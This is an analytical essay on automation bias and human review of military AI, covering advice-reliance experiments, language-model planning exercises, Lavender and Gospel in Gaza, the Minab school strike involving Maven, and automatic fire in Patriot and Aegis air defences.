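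Following wrong advice is not always a sign of bias. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and an officer has no other evidence, accepting its advice is sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. Accepting the advice is automation bias when the officer had contrary evidence, or time to look for some, and didn't use it.

### The aircraft-identification experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on advice with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used features such as its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to decide, and part of the aircraft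 was hidden.

After each answer, an adviser usually recommended an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. They were most likely to change them when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, however, they followed the algorithm more often than the human. They also changed more answers in the harder rounds, and those who had done well during practice changed fewer.

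The curve in the title relates reliance to a participant's background in AI, which combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They argue that complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know more recognise when to question it.

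However, the curve includes every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the drop from 25 to 16 per cent could reflect better judgement or just more stubbornness. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice. The evidence about real experts is limited, since only 25 people answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

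### Cadets and serving officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the civilians. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

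Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The published table covers 516 trials, nearly that many, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as rejecting the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

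*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides stronger evidence of aversion. The study tested a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong aversion to the algorithm, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Most people would want an officer to hesitate in those cases, and hesitation is an error only if the recommendation was sound. An experiment also can't easily reproduce the pressure from a superior who wants more targets quickly.

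Senior American officers report more trust in AI when it is precise, when people share control with it, and when fewer civilians die. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the technology's precision and the number of civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths.

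Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured what officers said about trust, and they may act differently when tired and short of time. They also knew how many people the technology would kill, which an officer weighing a real recommendation does not know. One respondent wanted strike systems to be more than 95 per cent accurate when no human could be held accountable. The illustrative detector described earlier comes very close to that accuracy, even though most of its alarms are false.

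Advice can also change moral judgements. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a human adviser or a humanoid robot. The cadets then chose among five options in a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. Saving every civilian would result in 6 million deaths, and saving every soldier would result in 4 million. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths. The robot persuaded 20 of its 41 cadets to change their answers, and the human persuaded 10 of 21, almost the same rate.

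The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. This isn't automation bias, because the dilemma has no agreed correct answer, but it suggests that many cadets held their views on a grave question weakly enough for the latest advice to change them. However, Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because the researchers kept asking.

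### Staffs that planned with a language model

Over-reliance is harder to measure when the advice comes from a language model, because an answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. For example, an officer who adopts a campaign plan with a sensible objective but an impossible supply schedule has taken both good and bad advice.

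Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. One was a wargame for officers on a course for theatre army staff. The organisers discouraged a team from using Donovan at first, and the team turned to it as soon as they were allowed. Donovan suggested a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the team built its thinking on that plan. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised that the plan was flawed, but one still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing the plan.

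They attribute this partly to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal. A human colleague's bad first draft can have the same effect, but a language model makes anchoring more likely because it can supply a complete, well-written draft before anyone has thought about the problem.

In the other exercise, students training as Army strategists wrote a US policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's initial recommendation, so they did not simply defer to it. But neither the students nor the model considered Taiwan, which the lead facilitator noticed at the end. Wilcox and Metcalf treat this as evidence that generative AI cannot reason abductively. That conclusion goes too far, since the students also missed Taiwan, and neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned it. The exercise is better evidence of an error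 of omission, because an adviser with the same blind spot as the staff will not warn them about it.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal. They report two events with one model, now old, and do not compare how often teams without AI became attached to a bad plan. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) gives a much more favourable account of an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, presenting language models as a way to add speed, depth and rigour to staff wargaming. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can help a staff test its own plan but mislead a staff that starts from the model's plan. Wilcox, writing with Anthony Pfaff in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (2025), warns against both underusing the technology and overselling it.

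### How many errors review leaves

Armed forces usually rely on human reviewers to catch a machine's mistakes. If software makes $N$ recommendations, a share $e$ of them are wrong and reviewers catch a share $d$ of the wrong ones, the number of errors that remain is

$$N \times e \times (1-d)$$

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors, 10 remain. But if all 20 errors come from an outdated file, and the reviewers check each recommendation against that same file, everything will appear to match and they will catch none. Preliminary findings on the Minab school strike suggest that this danger is a practical one.

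Adding reviewers helps only if they have independent ways to find a mistake. A second reviewer who independently catches half of what the first one missed would reduce the 10 remaining errors to five. If they all relied on the shared file, ten more reviewers would still leave 20 errors. Most real cases probably fall in between. If 12 of the errors came from the file and eight from misread images, reviewers who caught half of the image errors would leave 16. Independence therefore depends more on the evidence reviewers use than on their number. A reviewer who phones someone near the site may catch more errors than three who reopen the file.

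The share of errors that reviewers catch can also fall as the software improves. At a 2 per cent error rate, someone who approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time and has little reason to keep looking for faults. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose developers halve the error rate to 1 per cent, but reviewers relax and catch only 20 per cent of errors instead of 50. The number of errors left per 1,000 cases then falls from 10 to 8, when it would have fallen to 5 if reviewers had still caught half.

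The formula leaves out two kinds of error. The first is targets or threats that the software never flagged, which people will miss if they only review its recommendations. The second is good advice that reviewers reject. If they wrongly turn down 10 per cent of the 980 sound recommendations, they reject 98 of them while catching 10 errors. That may be acceptable for a list of planned strikes, because staff can look at the 98 again the next day, but it could be unacceptable for a ship under missile attack.

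### Which remedies have evidence

The best military evidence for training is the difference between cadets and civilians, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, and took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Cadets and civilians still differed after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Background in AI had no detectable effect of its own in that analysis, which counts against the idea that teaching cadets about AI made the difference. Something about military education or the people who choose it seems to help, but the experiment does not show what. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend making models fail during training so that planners see the models' limits first-hand, which is plausible, though they do not test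 it.

In a military setting, *Black Box Warfare* found that adding explanations reduced aversion. This helps only if people accept more of the right recommendations without accepting many more of the wrong ones. Research outside the military gives reason to worry about this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the model was wrong, raters who saw its judgement with evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than they did unaided. Seeing the judgement alone did no significant harm. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending.

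*Trusting the Tool* reviews research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. On the warship, the officer could check "airliner, because it is sending a civilian code" in seconds. "Hostile, because its movements resemble earlier attacks" sounds just as informative, but the officer would need a database and several hours to check it.

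Most of the evidence for confidence scores is indirect. Cadets responded sensibly to a general statement about an adviser's testing, which is different from a number attached to each recommendation. *Human-AI Complementarity* found that showing raters a wrong judgement with a confidence score made them less accurate than they were unaided. Scores can also be badly wrong, as with the overconfident Air Force targeting program described earlier. Officers would benefit more from knowing how often the system's past scores had proved correct in similar conditions.

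There is good support in other fields for asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend it for planners. But neither aircraft-identification experiment tested it, because both made every participant answer before the advice appeared. The over-reliance rates in those studies therefore come from people who were already using this remedy. An officer who first sees an aircraft as a red symbol on a screen may rely on the software more than the cadets did.

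The method used to make people think probably matters too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, found significant differences in over-reliance between only some of the methods it compared. Participants were generally worse at judging work that contained errors. Deciding before seeing the recommendation also takes time. An officer with three minutes can write down a guess first, but one with eight seconds probably can't. Deciding first may also make people cling to a wrong answer.

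### Loss of skill

Automation bias leads people to miss errors they have the skill to find, but people can also lose that skill. A staff officer who has let software write every supply plan for three years may read the next one with full attention and still not notice that it needs twice as many lorries as the brigade has. The officer would also struggle to write a plan if jamming cut off the software. Reminding the officer to be sceptical would not fix either problem.

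Wilcox and Metcalf warn that routinely handing thinking to machines could erode judgement that takes a career to build, though their two short exercises could not measure this. Klein's research gives a reason to expect such erosion, since people learn to recognise situations by making decisions and seeing the results. Junior officers may be more at risk than senior ones because they might never acquire the skill.

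The other evidence comes from civilian work and is weak. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) surveyed software engineers, most of whom said they would not use a language model's code in a live system without human review. Entry-level and mid-level engineers turned to language models before documentation or colleagues more often than senior engineers did. This shows a difference in habits, not a decline in ability, and the senior engineers had learned their trade before the models existed. *Trusting the Tool* cites more direct evidence from research on office work, where people given fluent help by a language model felt they understood a lot when they had learned the least. A staff officer who overestimated their understanding in this way would be a poor reviewer without realising it.

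Losing some skills may be worth it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" software would take over technical details and leave people more time for strategic choices and compliance with the law of war. Most commanders do not need to calculate fuel by hand, but they do need to notice when a plan's fuel figures are absurd, and it is unclear how much practice at the calculation that takes. Wilcox and Metcalf advise staff to stop using the software whenever they find that they no longer understand the plan, and to work without it until they do. That depends on staff noticing the problem, so regular exercises with the software switched off would be a safer test.

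## Human review of machine-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

Journalists and investigators have reconstructed how people approved targets in two recent wars. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person whom software had marked as a militant. In Iran, an American target that had passed several stages of review turned out to be a primary school. Most of the detail comes from anonymous sources, and neither military has published records that would confirm or refute their accounts.

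### Lavender and Gospel

Gospel, one of the Israeli military's targeting systems, mainly proposes buildings and other structures to attack. The military said on its website in November 2023 that Gospel gives an analyst a recommendation, and that the goal is a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A complete match could mean that the software had become very accurate or that analysts had stopped disagreeing with it. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until early 2023, said that his forces used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that during the 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day, and they attacked half of them.

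Lavender is software that the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Most of the public information about it comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It had learned from data about known members, so traits they shared, such as changing phones every few months, raised a person's score. Early in the war, the list of suspected militants reached 37,000 names. Another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force often bombed him there.

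According to the officers, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found about 90 per cent correct. The army then allowed units to use the list widely, without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women fighters. He felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

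If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed by mistake, though Abraham did not report how many of the 37,000 the military attacked. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone. The error rate also depends on what staff counted as correct. One officer said that the training data had included civil defence workers, so some people whom the checkers accepted as Hamas members may have been civilians under the law of war.

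Not all the officers thought people would have judged better. One told Abraham he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His concern is reasonable, but it supports careful use of statistics more than it supports a 20-second check.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial about identifying operatives is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, which the Guardian later reported. A colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from their resemblance to known ones, though he also said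 that people made the decisions. The military's and the officers' accounts of review could both be true, since a directive may require an independent examination that busy units do not carry out.

In December 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. Abraham's sources had given a similar limit. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said its forces acted lawfully. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch examined four of the military's digital tools, without access to the systems themselves, and concluded that their data were too incomplete and imprecise to support lawful targeting.

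In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May that year. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The military disputed the figures. Even if the figures are right, the gap between them does not measure Lavender's errors, because it includes deaths from other strikes and ground fighting, as well as fighters nobody had named. The evidence for the 20-second review is still the testimony of a few officers.

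### How a school became a target

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg News published the fullest reconstruction in September, which appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The reporters relied on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

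The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 showed one compound, and images from 2016 showed a fence and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018 a commercial satellite had photographed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website. But Just Security notes that the Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block, which were lawful targets. An accurate record would therefore have had to distinguish the school from the buildings around it.

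An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.

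NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites another report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, after the pitch and painted walls had appeared in commercial pictures. Either the images were older than reported or the people who studied them missed these features.

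In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, which left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. US Central Command entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System with the other candidates, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Much of the work of preparing such lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, took several minutes with Maven.

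According to CNN's sources, as summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, but commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. Analysts had updated the files on mobile and more threatening targets first, leaving fixed sites such as the compound until last. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old.

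No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. A specialist would have mapped the civilian surroundings, estimated who was likely to be present and looked for less dangerous ways to strike. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had since cut several of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. The officials blamed those cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning.

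The target still had to pass its usual reviewers, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in its classification as military remained high at every stage. US procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

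None of these accounts describes software ordering the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that this was his own assessment. If he is right, a human was in the loop. The problem was that successive reviewers relied on the same wrong record.

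### The dead and the UN finding

Counts of the dead differ. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 people killed, including 123 children. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* cites the Minab prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, but gives its own total of 168. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not treat the figure as final. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. In March, Reuters (2026) quoted Iran's ambassador as saying 150 students had died. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a toll of over 170.

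The UN mission and the Iranian prosecutor agree closely, despite having different interests. Some reports give 168 as the total number of dead and others give it as the number of children killed, so someone may have confused the two.

In September 2026, the mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". News reports differ on the crime. EconoTimes names the crime of attacking a civilian object, while Hindustan Times quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks that covers both Minab and a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The report does not bind any court. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence itself showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

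### Competing explanations

American officials first attributed the strike to data that people had failed to maintain. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime. Former military officials told the news site Semafor much the same. Military Times quotes a Ukrainian drone maker who had no inside knowledge of the strike but thought the missile had simply gone to the coordinates it was given.

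The disaster almost certainly would not have happened without the wrong entry, since the school reached the target list as a Guard facility. But the entry had been out of date for about ten years, and it led to deaths only when a command decided to act on it without looking at the site again. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

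The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also cited over-reliance on Maven. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They also said that users of tools such as Maven often develop expectations that differ from the contract. Palantir's denial addresses the charge that its software malfunctioned, but does little to address whether staff trusted the software to do a job it was not doing.

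Over-reliance is a less complete explanation if CNN's account is right. If the target-development platform already showed alerts about old intelligence, commanders overrode a machine's warning. Both accounts could be true, because the platform and Maven may be separate programs, and a reviewer working in Maven may never have seen the alerts. There may also have been too many alerts to be useful. If half of 1,000 files carried the same warning about their age, reviewers could not have used it to tell which of those 500 sites was a school.

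Cuts to the civilian-harm teams removed people who might have found out. Hegseth made the cuts against the advice of top commanders, all of whom wanted to keep the programme when he asked them in 2025, as Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) quotes current and former officials who thought the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Their judgement covers many operations, and the officials who described the Minab inquiry were unsure whether a specialist review would have raised questions about this site. A review would have had a fair chance of doing so, though, because specialists mapping civilian life would have looked at information other than the target file.

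The last explanation is the pace that superiors ordered. With another month, analysts might have reached the fixed sites, but they might also have repeated the earlier reviews that left the entry unchanged.

The public evidence best supports two causes together, the stale entry and the decision to strike before staff had refreshed the files. Over-reliance on Maven is plausible but less certain, because the evidence for it is what anonymous officials said their colleagues expected. Many of the people offering explanations also have a stake in which one is accepted. Palantir has a contract to protect, officials may want to protect their own branch of the military, and critics of Hegseth already opposed his staff cuts.

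### How many reviewers 1,000 targets need

The pace of the opening day can be converted into working hours. Suppose a team needs 30 minutes to review one target, which is an assumption for illustration and not an official standard. A thousand targets then take

$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 = 500 \text{ hours}$$

Dividing 500 by 24 gives 20.8, so about 21 teams would have to work without a break to review every target in a day. If teams worked eight-hour shifts, Central Command would need 63 of them. With an analyst, an imagery specialist and a lawyer in each team, that comes to 189 people.

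Staff do not have to do all of this on the first day of a war, because they can prepare fixed targets in advance. If they spread the same 500 hours over five days, they need only four or five teams on duty at any time. The total also falls if some of the work is already done. If staff had properly reviewed 800 of the targets and needed only five minutes to check each one for changes, those 800 would take about 67 hours and the other 200 would take 100. Seven teams could finish that in a day.

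The Minab site was already in the files, and staff could easily mistake an old file for finished work. An existing file really saves time only if somebody has looked at the site recently. For Minab, five minutes with a new satellite image would have been more useful than half an hour with the old entry.

The same calculation applies to the civilian-harm team. Ten people working ten hours a day could have reviewed 1,000 targets in five days, spending half an hour on each. The one person left at Central Command would have needed 50 days. In practice, specialists would have concentrated on sites close to civilians, but one person could not have reviewed many of those in the time available either.

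### The unpublished inquiry

The officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. President Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran was to blame and said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, KEYT reported. Members of Congress told that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since then, according to the same report. For several months, officials have described the report as nearly complete. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits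 Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was ongoing.

A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This leaves a loophole, because the 30 days start only when the Pentagon considers the investigation finished. The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October, and the report still seems unpublished. Democrats have signalled they will investigate the administration's handling of the war when they take control of both houses of Congress next year, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

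### Changes to targeting after the strike

Central Command changed its procedures before publication. It made dozens of changes to the software with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

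These changes suggest that Central Command saw unchecked intelligence as part of the problem. They also show that Maven could do the kind of checking some staff had wrongly assumed it was already doing, once developers had built the feature. They do not prove that the missing feature caused the strike, because an organisation may fix whatever is easiest to fix, and adding a software check is much easier than telling a president that his opening attack must wait another month.

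The changes do less to address staffing and pace. In August the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the civilian-harm programme, and in October Central Command held a symposium on the subject. Neither limits how many targets commanders may approve in a day. Commanders in a hurry could dismiss Maven's new warnings, just as they reportedly dismissed the earlier alerts.

The new checks could also increase the reliance that the officials criticised, because staff now have good reason to expect Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Central Command could test for this by planting known errors in practice files and counting how many its reviewers catch with and without the software's warnings. Maven also cannot correct the military's main intelligence database, so a person still has to change any outdated entry it flags. Nobody changed the record after the analyst's note in 2019.

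## Human control of weapons that act faster than people

The staff who approved the Minab target had days to check its file, and their commanders could have given them more. But a ship's crew can't get more time when a missile is coming towards them. Either a person approves each shot after a glance at the screen, or someone decides in advance when the weapon may fire by itself.

### Why armed forces delegate

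Missile defence is the oldest reason for letting weapons fire without waiting for a person. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine Exocet missile hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield. Her crew had fired no weapons or decoys, and 20 of them died. An automatic gun would at least have fired, and the risk of it hitting the wrong target would have been low, since hardly anything except a missile flies that fast a few metres above the open sea.

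Jamming is another reason to let drones attack without human approval, because a drone that needs a distant operator's approval can't attack once its radio link is jammed. Ukrainian and Russian units partly avoid this problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, but the cable limits its range and can snag or break. A drone that can finish an attack on its own needs neither the radio link nor the cable.

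Large numbers of attackers create a similar problem. If 60 drones reach a base within two minutes, the defenders have to stop one every two seconds. If an officer had to approve each shot, most of the drones would get through. More officers would help only up to a point, because they would have to avoid choosing the same targets.

The enemy's automation also matters, because if one side's defences respond in two seconds and the other's in twenty, the slower side loses ships. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that American policy has to take account of what adversaries are going to introduce (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, claims that competitors already use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but it gives no examples.

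Delegation can also save lives on both sides. An uncrewed boat can hold its fire and move closer to a suspicious vessel, whereas frightened sailors might feel they had to shoot first.

These arguments are very strong for defence, because the attacker picks the moment and the defender cannot slow the attack down. They are weaker for attacks. Central Command's planners were not about to be hit when they put a fixed compound on their list, and a commander who plans such a strike can usually wait an hour. Attacking a rocket launcher that will drive away in five minutes falls somewhere in between.

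### How many seconds a person gets

The following figures are illustrative. A ship's radar picks up a low-flying missile as it comes over the horizon, 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 83 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it arrives in 29. The ship's software needs 10 seconds to track and classify the missile, and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it. The time left for a person is

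$$t_{\text{person}} = \frac{d}{v} - t_{\text{classify}} - t_{\text{intercept}}$$

where $d$ is the distance at which the radar detects the missile and $v$ is the missile's speed.

For the slower missile, that leaves 48 seconds. An officer could use them to ask whether a friendly aircraft is due and to check for an identification signal. But if eight missiles arrive together and the officer assesses them one at a time, there are only six seconds for each. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had more than three minutes to assess a single aircraft and still misidentified it.

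Against the faster missile, the interceptor would be 6 seconds too late even if it launched the moment the software finished, so removing the person would not solve the problem. The ship has to detect the missile sooner or use a quicker defence. If a radar aircraft spotted the missile at 60 km, the officer would have about 36 seconds to decide, so better sensors can give people as well as machines more time. A gun such as Phalanx reaches only about 1.5 km, which the faster missile covers in under two seconds. That is too short for anyone to approve the burst, so a person has to turn on automatic fire beforehand.

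### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy both have air defences that can fire automatically, but the two services have supervised them differently. Patriot, the Army's truck-mounted system, shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. The software classifies an object by its speed, height, path and reply to an electronic identification signal. An operator has to approve the launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

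On Aegis ships, officers write rules for automatic fire that the Navy calls doctrine statements. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes them in *Army of None* (2018). One rule might allow automatic fire at anything that flies low and fast from a certain direction and doesn't identify itself as friendly, while firing at any other contact still requires an officer's approval. The captain turns rules on and off as the situation changes, and a separate switch blocks all firing.

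CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) compares the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems and argues that organisations can build automation bias into their procedures. The Army's training and doctrine encouraged crews to trust Patriot, while the Navy's kept the ship's officers in charge of Aegis. CSET uses Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to show what can go wrong.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A day or so later, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and hit it without hurting anyone. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

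In findings published in 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded that Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew had a poor picture of nearby air traffic. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it.

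The F/A-18 case shows how a crew can lose track of what a machine will do next. According to Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers readied without meaning to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers removed the last thing stopping it from firing.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It judged the system a success against Iraq's ballistic missiles, but found that the identification equipment had worked badly and that air defences had shared too little information. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than this war, in which Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the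 nine real attacks. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

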